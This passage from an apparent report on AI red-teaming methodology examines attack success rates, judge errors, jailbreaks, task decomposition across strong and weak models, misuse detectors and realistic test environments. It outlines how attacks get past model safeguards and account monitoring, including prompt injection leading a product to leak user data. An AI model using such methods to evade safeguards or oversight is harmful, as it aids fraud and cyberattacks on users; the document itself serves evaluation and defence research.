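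Clinicians in another study agreed with each other much more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians each rated the same 90 simulated chatbot conversations, some with suicidal users. Their agreement was 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance. An automated judge using the same criteria agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81.

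The two studies used different statistics, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is wide. One likely reason is that Bentley's clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. It is easier to check for a question than to rate a reply's safety out of five. The clinicians also all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and had trained together beforehand. Their agreement shows that they applied the criteria in the same way, but Jafari's psychiatrists might have disagreed just as much about which criteria to put on the form.

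### What an attack success rate estimates

Even if everyone agreed on how to judge every reply, the resulting success rates might not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a medical trial to explain why. Suppose that 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for two years, and 40 per cent of patients on the old one survive for three. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, because they cover different periods.

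An attack success rate also estimates the probability that a goal drawn from some wider population of goals will succeed, under some set of conditions and by some definition of success. The conditions include the number of tries, the target's settings and what the attacker knows. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates should be compared only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability accurately. In practice, a list of prompts stands in for the population of goals and a judge for the definition of success, and either can be a poor substitute.

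### One try or 392

Their main example comes from Huang and colleagues, who in 2023 compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model. The first attack, Generation Exploitation, left each harmful request unchanged and repeated it under different model settings. The second, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, used a program to search for a string of characters to add to the request. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for the first attack, which was their own, and 0.31 for the second, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

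But they had counted the two attacks differently. Generation Exploitation collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and passed the most promising one to the judge. Greedy Coordinate Gradient got a single reply. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98

Generation Exploitation gets 392 tries at each request and counts as successful if any one of them works, so a model that refused each request 99 times out of 100 would count as broken on 98 per cent of requests. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but comparing the two success rates cannot establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the other attack 392 tries as well, using the strings its search produced along the way.

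They also repeated the experiment, collecting 49 replies to each request under every setting. On the 13B model, single tries succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under almost all settings, but the success rate for the best of 49 tries rose steadily as the settings made the model's choice of words more random.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Under one setting, a model always answers two of ten harmful requests and refuses the other eight. Under a more random setting, it answers each of the ten a fifth of the time. A single try succeeds 20 per cent of the time on average under both settings. After 49 tries at each request, the share of requests answered at least once is still 20 per cent under the first setting but almost 100 per cent under the second.

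Repeating an unaltered request can work almost as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 tries per request but allowing the unaltered requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unaltered requests succeeded 31 per cent of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, with the model's output set to be very random, the success rate was 83 per cent. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had succeeded 88 per cent of the time on this model, and most had succeeded less than 60 per cent of the time.

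The 83 per cent is probably too high, because it depends on a classifier released by Huang and colleagues that seems to overcount successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used the same classifier for a similar test in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sending 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. The classifier found at least one success for 80 per cent of the requests, while a language model following written criteria found one for 50 per cent and an informal reading by hand found one for about 42 per cent. Some of the replies were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Still, none of these requests had succeeded on a single try, so repetition did make a difference.

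Changing the number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On another small model, Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack based on rewriting the request succeeded 64 per cent of the time and one based on a fictional scenario 32 per cent. When they allowed both attacks at most five replies per request, the rewriting attack succeeded 16 per cent of the time and the fictional scenario 66 per cent. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not fully explain the reversal.

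### "Harmful" prompts that were harmless

Chu's list contained 160 requests, ten for each of 16 activities that AI companies' policies restrict. When sent once and unaltered, the requests succeeded between 31 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and for a few activities the rate reached 80 per cent or more. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. This is a simpler explanation for the high success rates than the models being very unsafe.

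They examined the ten requests about political activities most closely. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, only one of the ten requests was clearly forbidden, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Most asked whether the model could do something, such as write policy proposals for a candidate, and a model that replies by asking for details of the campaign has broken no rule. In the sample replies that Chu's team published, Llama 3 refused the clearly forbidden request.

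Whether a request is "borderline" is also a judgement, so other readers might group a few requests differently. Even so, the 80 per cent is hardly a reliable measure of how often GPT-4 broke the policy. Such a list also cannot show which harms a model is worst at preventing, because nobody matched the categories for difficulty. A higher rate for politics than for crime may only mean that the political requests were milder.

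### When the judge makes mistakes

Even when the prompts are sound and both targets get the same number of tries, the judge's errors can make one target look safer than the other. Let a be the true success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

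The real successes make up a share a of all attacks, and the judge accepts TPR × a of them. The failures make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge wrongly accepts FPR × (1 − a). The attack success rate that it reports will on average be the sum:

E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two equally safe systems. Half of all attacks succeed against each, and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's replies. With the first system, the judge recognises 90 per cent of real successes but also counts 30 per cent of failures as successes. In 100 attacks, it counts 45 real successes and 15 false ones, so it reports a success rate of 60 per cent. With the second system, it recognises 76 per cent of real successes and counts 16 per cent of failures as successes. This gives 38 real successes and 8 false ones, a reported rate of 46 per cent.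 A bank choosing between these two chatbots would prefer the second for no good reason, even if it knew that the judge was equally accurate on both.

If testers know the judge's two error rates for each system, they can work backwards:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both systems then come out at 0.5, as they should.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of attacks succeed, and a judge correctly flags 90 per cent of the successes but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the failures. The measured success rate will be about 6 per cent, and most of the successes counted will be false. Mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies and its errors are independent, then after 392 tries per request, a model that never gave a harmful reply would be counted as having failed on 98 per cent of requests.

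Real judges disagree enough to change conclusions. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion in which a rule-based judge gave a jailbreak a success rate of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64 and 36 per cent, which reversed the order of the two models.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges of whether an attack succeeded, using eight attacks against three small models. The first is a keyword judge, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier from Huang and colleagues. The third is a language model that checks for refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

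| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Model with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Fictional scenario | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68% | 20% | 27% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help. The classifier scored translation much higher than the third judge did and the other two attacks much lower, so neither judge was simply stricter than the other. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the third judge against independent human labels, so the table shows how far the judges disagree but not how often each is wrong.

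Two studies that compared automated judges with human labels seem to contradict each other. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on 730 labelled replies. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92 per cent of the time on one dataset and 95 per cent on the other. The HarmBench classifier agreed 88 per cent of the time on the first dataset. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including HarmBench, against 6,642 human labels and found that they did little better than chance. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B to plain harmful requests, HarmBench was right only 45 per cent of the time.

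The main difference is probably in the replies. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out nearly all the obvious refusals that any judge can recognise. By the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful. The near-chance accuracy it reports therefore applies to difficult replies and is weak evidence of a judge's accuracy on everything a model writes. But difficult replies are the ones that inflate an attack success rate. Mu found a milder form of this problem in a dataset without refusals, where one judge was right 86 per cent of the time overall, yet a third of the successes it reported were false.

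False positives can determine which attack looks best. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sends thousands of slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that looks most harmful, which gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Using several judges did not reliably fix this, because for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

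### Answers of no use to a criminal

Judges also differ because people want to know different things. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes definitions of success that range from any failure to refuse to a reply that gives correct, complete and usable help. A confident recipe for a poison that would not work is a success under the first definition but not the last. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) lists several kinds of hollow success, including replies that are off-topic, incoherent, factually wrong or impossible to carry out.

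Counting every answer that breaks the rules can therefore exaggerate the danger. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Because nobody can safely test whether bomb instructions work, they trained models to refuse harmless questions, such as maths problems, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals on maths, but the accuracy of the answers fell by up to 92 per cent, a drop that a judge looking only for refusals would have missed.

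More capable models lose much less of their performance when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of science questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal score under a jailbreak. Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7 per cent, and only about 2 per cent under the strongest jailbreak. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

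The questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers reported the best result from ten ways of asking each one, to reflect what a determined attacker might achieve. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 per cent. Testers can therefore still discount some jailbroken work as useless, but they now have almost no reason to discount a strong model's answers to factual questions.

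Testers could report both whether a reply broke a rule and how useful it was. An engineer repairing a filter needs to know about every reply that got through, even the useless ones, while someone estimating what a criminal could do with the model needs to know which replies were correct.

### Checking the judge

Some of these problems are fairly easy to fix. Written criteria help programs as well as clinicians. The two best judges in Mu's comparison break the decision into parts. JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, while StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. JADES wrongly counted only 4 to 6 per cent of failed attacks as successes. Its makers also created one of the two datasets, but it came first on the other as well. Both datasets are in English, so the bank would need to check separately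 how well such a judge handles Polish.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each target and each kind of attack. The bank could have two employees label a few hundred replies from each chatbot it is considering, compare their labels with the program's, and correct the rates with the formula above. The sample must include replies that the program marked as safe, so that the bank can estimate how many successful attacks the program missed. The correction also requires a reasonably good judge. If the judge's true and false positive rates are only 10 percentage points apart, an error of 2 points in the measured rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate.

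For subjects such as poisons or debt law, experts have to supply the labels. Jafari and colleagues suggest recording how the experts disagree instead of averaging their labels. If two debt advisers call a reply from a bank's chatbot harmless and a third calls it dangerous, the bank's managers should see all three opinions before deciding how cautious the chatbot should be.

It is easier to fix how successes are counted than how they are judged. Nguyen and colleagues ask researchers to state what counts as a success, to plot the success rate against the number of tries, and to give unaltered requests as many tries as the attack gets. A reader could then compare two attacks at one try, ten tries or a hundred.

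Much red teaming does not need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that look for examples of bad behaviour, which they call a kind of "existence proof". When the Polish-speaking employee finds an answer that would lead a customer into an unexpected overdraft fee, the managers can read it, decide customers shouldn't see it, and have it fixed. They need a good judge and a consistent count when they want to claim that the new version gives such answers less often than the old one.

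## Testing one model when attackers can use several

Even with an accurate judge, a test of one model doesn't measure what a fraudster can do by getting different parts of what he wants from different models.

Suppose an attacker wants to send a bank's Polish customers a fake letter asking for their passwords, but his Polish is poor. A leading chatbot refuses to write it. He then asks it for a courteous letter about a change to overdraft fees, which any bank employee might need, and has a small model on his laptop add the request for passwords. A red team testing the leading chatbot for help with fraud would record a refusal of the first request and see nothing wrong with the second.

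Researchers call this decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. In this example, one part is still plainly malicious, but the attacker sends it to a model that rarely refuses.

The argument that such attacks defeat single-model tests has four premises. Many harmful tasks combine a hard but innocent part with an easy but malicious part. A model accepts or refuses a request based on what that request contains. Attackers also have a weaker model that refuses little. And they can divide the task and combine the results. If all four are true, an attacker can cause the harm using two models that each pass a misuse test, without jailbreaking either. The strong model passes because it refuses harmful requests, and the weak one passes because it can't do the hard part.

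### Two models that each pass

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, turned this argument into a formal threat model. An attacker has a set of models, M, and wants an output o that meets some malicious condition, written r(o) = 1. At turn n the attacker reads the transcript τ of all earlier prompts and replies, then picks a prompt x_n and a model m_n:

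a(M, τ, r) = (x_n, m_n)

The attacker wins if the reply, o_n = m_n(x_n), meets the condition, and otherwise tries again until N turns have passed. A single-model test is the special case in which M contains only one model or copies of it. Therefore, even if every model in M passes when tested alone, the set as a whole may still be unsafe.

The definition has to limit what the attacker can do without a model. Otherwise, someone who could already write the malicious output would count as misusing any model that copied it out for them. Jones and colleagues therefore study attackers who can't do the work by hand, mostly because these attackers want to automate it and must choose one strategy in advance.

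The researchers tried manual decomposition, in which a person decides how to divide the task, and automated decomposition. In the automated method, the weak model proposes three harmless tasks related to the malicious one, the strong model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as worked examples.

The main experiment used manual decomposition. The goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw, which an attacker could slip into software that other people use. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, wrote 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 examples. A Claude model wrote a secure program, and a weaker open-weight model added the flaw. Every model also tried the task alone, both in a single request and in the same two steps. The two-step version separates the effect of splitting the task from the effect of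 adding a second model.

| Weak model | Alone, one request | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Opus alone never succeeded, nearly always because it refused. Its best-known combination is with Llama 2 70B. Together the two models succeeded 42.7 per cent of the time, while neither exceeded 3.3 per cent alone. Splitting the task does not explain the improvement, since the two Mistral models did worse when each carried out both steps by itself.

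The other pairs support this point less well. Mistral 7B and Mixtral already succeeded about a quarter of the time alone, so nobody who tested them for this harm would have called them safe. Adding Opus doubled Mistral 7B's success rate but raised Mixtral's by only six percentage points, which could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of almost three points. Llama 2 13B was apparently too weak to make much use of the help. Combining models adds most when the weak model can do the malicious part of the task but little else.

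GPT-4 judged the programs, and no security expert checked them. Jones and colleagues mention that even some of their own team struggled to assess the code without a model's help. GPT-4 could make different mistakes on clumsy programs than on polished ones, but those mistakes would have to be very large to explain the gap between 3 and 43 per cent.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers combined two image generators to make explicit pictures, which the stronger one refuses to produce. They labelled the results by eye, in shuffled order, without knowing which system had made each picture. On three sets of 100 prompts, the pair succeeded 14, 30 and 54 per cent of the time. The best rates for either generator alone were 4, 2 and 12 per cent.

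Automated decomposition helped less. On 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time alone and 21.5 per cent with Opus. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models, also reached 10.8 per cent by solving related tasks it had set itself. Testing that model alone could have found this weakness. The researchers did not try very hard to jailbreak the strong models, and they acknowledge that a good jailbreak might have beaten a combination of models on some tasks.

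Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that a model can also become more dangerous when someone trains it on safe answers from another, well-guarded model.

### Harder questions and newer models

The models of early 2024 are now very old, and the programming problems left it unclear how much attackers needed the strong model. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) argues that most safety benchmarks cannot settle this because their tasks are too easy. On HarmBench's questions about cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons, most of the weak models tested scored above 80 per cent with a simple jailbreak. Tests of dangerous knowledge are harder, but models with safeguards rarely refuse to answer them. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 per cent of the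 questions on one such test, so it could not show whether anyone had got round a refusal.

Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift as the help that the strong model adds:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

r_attack is the share of the harmful tasks T that an attacker completes by using the strong model, and r_weak is the share that the weak, unguarded model completes when asked directly. Measuring the difference between the two shares required questions that a weak model gets wrong and a guarded model refuses. A model wrote 4,800 candidates, and 50 questions about biology were kept.

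GPT-5 got 1.3 per cent of these right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7 per cent. Decomposition, which splits each question into harmless-looking ones and leaves a small open model to combine the answers, raised it to 45.3 per cent, or 50.6 per cent after the researchers had trained the small model to split questions better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to jailbreak, and the best jailbreaks reached 88.7 per cent, compared with 82.0 per cent for decomposition. Decomposition therefore helped attackers most against the best-guarded model, so a developer whose model resists jailbreaks cannot assume that it also resists decomposition.

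The rise from 1.3 to 50.6 per cent overstates the uplift, however. The questions are multiple-choice and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, while the weak model alone scored about as well as guessing. If every question has four options, guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the uplift is nearer 25 points than 49. An answer also counted as correct if several strong models agreed on it, and picking the right option does not show that someone could grow a pathogen.

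*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Each model received 12 fixed prompts that followed a crime from planning to expansion. A judge scored each reply on how ready it was to use, from 1 for a refusal to 6 for a tool that runs almost by itself. Replies to harmless-sounding prompts scored 0.86 points higher on average than replies to openly criminal ones.

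Both versions split the crime into the same 12 steps but gave different purposes, such as research for a security talk instead of fraud. The 0.86 points therefore measure the effect of a cover story, although Mai and colleagues attribute them to decomposition. The result still supports the premise that a model responds to the request it receives, since both versions asked for the same information.

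On the same scale, 88.5 per cent of replies scored 1 or 2, which means a refusal or generic information. When requests were framed as harmless, the most helpful model was a small open-weight one with its safety training removed. It averaged 3.26, against 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For these crimes, a fraudster might do better with the small model alone, though the study did not test any combination of models and used only basic jailbreaks.

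An attacker can also use one model several times. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested an agent that used each of nine models to work towards two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon. Its average success rate was 18.7 per cent when it made all the requests in one message, 26 per cent when it made them one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4 per cent when it made them in separate sessions, where the model could not see the earlier ones. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the agent spread out its requests.

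A run counted as a success if it obtained at least half of the components on a checklist, so some successful runs produced only part of a weapon or kit. Results also varied widely around the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were no easier to misuse across sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol supplied none of the components under any arrangement. That last result could reflect strong safeguards, but some of the questions were close to school science, so a fault in the set-up is also possible. Isak and Dressman claim only that the method works on some models. They kept each attack within one family of models and expect that sending each part to the model with the weakest safeguards for it would work better.

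### What companies have caught attackers doing

These experiments show what attackers could do. Some evidence of their actual behaviour comes from AI companies' reports on banned accounts, and several of these reports describe people who use more than one model.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly use more than one AI model. One covert propaganda operation, probably Russian, had ChatGPT write prompts for what appeared to be another company's video model. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, though OpenAI could not tell whether they did so.

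The closest match to the argument involved several accounts using one company's model. A Russian-speaking malware developer asked ChatGPT for plainly malicious code, and it refused. He then asked for separate components that have legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere, filling the role of the second model himself. Another group, whose operators wrote in Korean, seems to have given each account its own technical task.

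A refusal does not always stop an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. In the wider effort, operators ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. A red team would rightly have scored the refusal as a pass, but the campaign went ahead anyway. It achieved very little, and most posts drew no reaction.

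By 2026 some attackers were stealing access to AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI vendor's test system into revealing its access keys for several AI providers, then used the keys for further attacks. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic. Some of the activist's AI agents were assigned to check findings from different AI models.

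These reports leave little doubt that attackers use several models and accounts. They are weaker evidence for the division of work the argument depends on, in which a strong model does the innocent part and a weak one does the malicious part. Attackers may also pick a second model because it is cheaper, makes video, or is one they have a stolen key for. A company can see the requests to its own models but seldom what happens to the answers, so it would usually miss the malicious half of a divided task. Anthropic also selects notable cases and warns that they are not typical.

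It is equally hard to tell from the outside whether someone split a task on purpose. Brown and colleagues begin with the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. They treat his questions as decomposition, but people usually ask about a plan piece by piece, and their account gives no sign that he was trying to avoid a refusal. The motive makes no difference to a safeguard that checks one request at a time.

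### When splitting a task fails

The hardest step in making a particular weapon may have no other use, so a guarded model can recognise it. A polite letter about overdraft fees, by contrast, looks the same whether a bank or a fraudster asks for it. Brown's results suggest that biology lies in between. GPT-5 answered only 48.3 per cent of the smaller questions, even though the attacker had written them to look harmless. A single-model test will probably miss more when the hard part of a task is ordinary writing, programming or image-making than when it is specialised weapons work.

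How much the models help also depends on the attacker's own skill. A competent programmer needs the strong model only to write a sound program, and can then insert a security flaw by hand. Testing whether the strong model writes malicious code would miss this help, just as it misses the help given to a weaker model. An expert who could write the whole program needs neither model, except to save time. A beginner may not know how to divide the task or notice when the reassembled result is wrong. Automated decomposition is meant for such people, but it brought the smaller gains in the 2024 experiments.

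The premise most likely to hold is that attackers can get weak models that seldom refuse, since people can remove the safety training from open-weight models. But once a weak model is good enough at the hard part of a task, an attacker no longer needs to combine it with a strong one. Jones and colleagues predicted that combinations would grow more dangerous as both models improved, which their table supports only in part. Opus added about 39 points to the better of Llama 2 70B's two solo rates, 25 to Mistral 7B's and 6 to Mixtral's, so it added less to models that did better alone. Combinations can therefore become more dangerous overall even if the strong model accounts for less of the danger.

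### What the strong model adds

Marginal risk is the extra risk a model creates beyond what people could already do without it. The concept addresses a common objection to red-team findings, that an attacker could have found the same information in a library. Uplift, as Brown and colleagues define it, measures one part of marginal risk. In a test with several models, the developer should compare the combination's results with those of the weak model alone, not with the strong model's refusals.

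The result depends on which models the assessor assumes attackers already have. Before any Claude 3 model existed, an attacker with Llama 2 70B could write flawed programs 3.3 per cent of the time at best. Adding Haiku raised the rate to 39.0 per cent, and adding Opus instead raised it to 42.7. Opus therefore added almost forty percentage points compared with having no Claude model, but less than four, which is within the margin of error, if Haiku was already on sale. If every developer compares a new model with the latest existing ones, each release can look nearly harmless while attackers' abilities keep growing.

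Few studies measure the baseline well. Mai and colleagues rated the information in replies on a scale that compares it with the results of an ordinary web search, but experts estimated what a search would have found instead of running one. The researchers list this among the study's limitations. A better test would give two groups of people the same task, with one group using the models and the other using only a search engine.

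Companies' findings on how much AI helps attackers seem to conflict. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT gave the Russian-speaking developer any capability he could not have got from public sources, and Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that attackers were mostly using it to improve tactics they already had. A year later Anthropic concluded that AI had let individuals run campaigns that used to take teams. The French-speaking activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets.

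Some of the difference may be real, because models improved a great deal between the two reports. But the companies also measured different things. OpenAI asked whether attackers could do anything new, while Anthropic looked at how fast, widely and deeply they could work. Anthropic agrees that none of the hacking operations relied on an entirely new technique. For example, a fraudster who could already hire a Polish translator gains no new ability from a chatbot, but he can now write a thousand letters in an evening. Anthropic had no comparison group either, so its account of what the activist could have done without AI is an informed estimate.

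### Testing pairs and watching users

The direct remedy is to test models together. Jones and colleagues want developers to do this before release and to repeat it for as long as a model is in use, because each new model creates new combinations. Twenty models make 190 pairs, or 380 if it matters which one does the hard part, and that leaves out groups of three. A developer could keep the work manageable by testing each new model with the same one or two capable open-weight models without safeguards. It would replace these as better ones appear, because testing with an old one would make the new model look safer than it is.

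Finding a dangerous pair of models is easier than fixing it. If the strong model only wrote a polite letter about overdraft fees, its developer could prevent the harm only by making the model refuse to write such letters for anyone, including the bank. Jones and colleagues accept that useful abilities will sometimes help attackers, and suggest that developers weigh an ability's overall benefits and risks.

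Developers can also look for patterns across a user's requests. Brown and colleagues scored detectors by how often they ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A standard filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks. When a larger model reviewed a user's most suspicious past requests together, its score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still lower the detector's accuracy by hiding the harmful requests among many harmless ones.

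Isak and Dressman built a detector that records which components of a known attack each user has collected, whatever reason the user gave for wanting them. It caught 75.0 per cent of attacks, while a detector that examined one session at a time caught 44.6 per cent. Experts must list the components of each attack in advance, so the detector depends on its designers' predictions, as a red team does.

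The detector also raises false alarms. If half of the 336 test cases were attacks, the published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.6 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a group of 10,000 users with one attacker, it would flag about 360 innocent people. The true figure might be lower, because the harmless test cases included failed attacks, which look more suspicious than ordinary conversations. But a company would still need a second check before banning anyone.

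Monitoring each account separately fails if the attacker has many accounts. In an extreme case reported in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train another model on them. A criminal group could divide a task among accounts in the same way. Companies can link accounts by payment card, device or internet address, but an attacker who steals an API key inherits the owner's good record.

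When an attacker uses several providers, each sees only part of the work unless the providers share their findings. OpenAI learned that a propaganda group caught by Anthropic was linked to one it had itself banned in 2024, and it learned this only because Anthropic published its findings. Sharing helps with models that companies host, but it cannot reveal requests to a model that runs on the attacker's own computer, as DeepSeek and Qwen did in the Chinese operation and as the small model does on the fraudster's laptop.

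## How test environments differ from deployed systems

Single-model tests leave out other AI models, and CSET argues that most red-teaming exercises also leave out the systems around a model and what people later do with its output. This is understandable because testers have limited time, but many of the harms that worry researchers and governments do not come from a model alone.

CSET gives the example of a hacker who gets access to a powerful language model. How much the model helps him depends on his skill, how he uses it, and the network he wants to break into. Testers who work with the model alone can imitate his skill and the way he uses the model, but not the network. If the model writes a working attack on one kind of server, they can't tell whether the attack would get him into a bank's network or whether someone at the bank would notice it within minutes.

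Products built on a model raise the same problem. An app may exchange data with a search engine or a weather service, and the exchange can cause faults. The developer of the bank's model could have tested it for months without finding a leak through the balance look-up, because the bank added the look-up later.

### Models and products at Microsoft

By October 2024 Microsoft's AI red team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Some of the products were bare models, and others were complete systems such as assistants and plug-ins. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* warns that an attack may work on a bare model but fail against the finished product. It also warns that testers who ignore the product's databases, filters and cloud services will probably miss weaknesses that real attackers would use.

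In one operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to find out which internal functions a product could run. The team then planted instructions in content that the product would read, so that the model wrote a script calling those functions. Running the script extracted users' private data. A test of the model alone could have shown at most that it follows planted instructions, because without the product there are no such functions to call and no user data to expose.

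In another case, a team tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the team typed the request, but often complied when the instructions were written on an image. Testers who only typed their requests would have reported that the model was fairly safe.

The team also jailbroke a language model and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs. The result was an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation, built from parts that anyone can get. Microsoft calls it a proof of concept, so it shows that someone could build such a system but not how many people it would fool.

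The same failure can do more harm in one product than in another. Microsoft compares a model used for creative writing with the same model used to summarise patients' records. An invented detail may improve a story but could be dangerous in a medical record, and a test of the model alone would give the same result for both uses.

### Seven features of a realistic test

A test is realistic to the extent that it matches the deployed system, and the attacks on it, in seven ways: the target's configuration, its tools and data, its safeguards, the defenders, the time available, the attacker's knowledge, and the consequences of being caught. Few tests match in all seven, and each mismatch can make the deployed system look safer or riskier than it is.

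| Feature | The risk looks too small if | The risk looks too large if |
|---|---|---|
| Target configuration | the test leaves out old or badly set-up machines that the real system includes | the test copy has weaker settings or older patches |
| Tools and data | the target lacks tools and documents that the real product has | the target has permissions that the real product lacks |
| Safeguards | testers attack a version with stricter filters than the released one | testers switch the safeguards off |
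| Defenders | the test's defenders are more alert than real ones | nobody watches for intruders |
| Time | attackers stop after a few days or a fixed budget | attackers work undisturbed for longer than defenders would allow |
| Attacker's knowledge | attackers know less than a former employee would | attackers get a head start that outsiders lack |
| Consequences of being caught | attackers obey rules that criminals ignore | failed attempts cost the attackers nothing |

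These errors affect one another, so their effects don't simply add up. For example, a fraudster can keep trying long after the bank's specialists have stopped, but that helps him little if the fraud department closes his account on the first evening.

Whether a mismatch matters also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Switching the safeguards off is right for finding out what a model is capable of, and the result misleads only if someone reads it as a measure of what the public can do with the released product.

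### How a cyber range works

The differences are easiest to see in tests of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs many of these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. It gives an AI agent a computer with standard hacking tools and a goal somewhere in the network, then leaves the agent to work.

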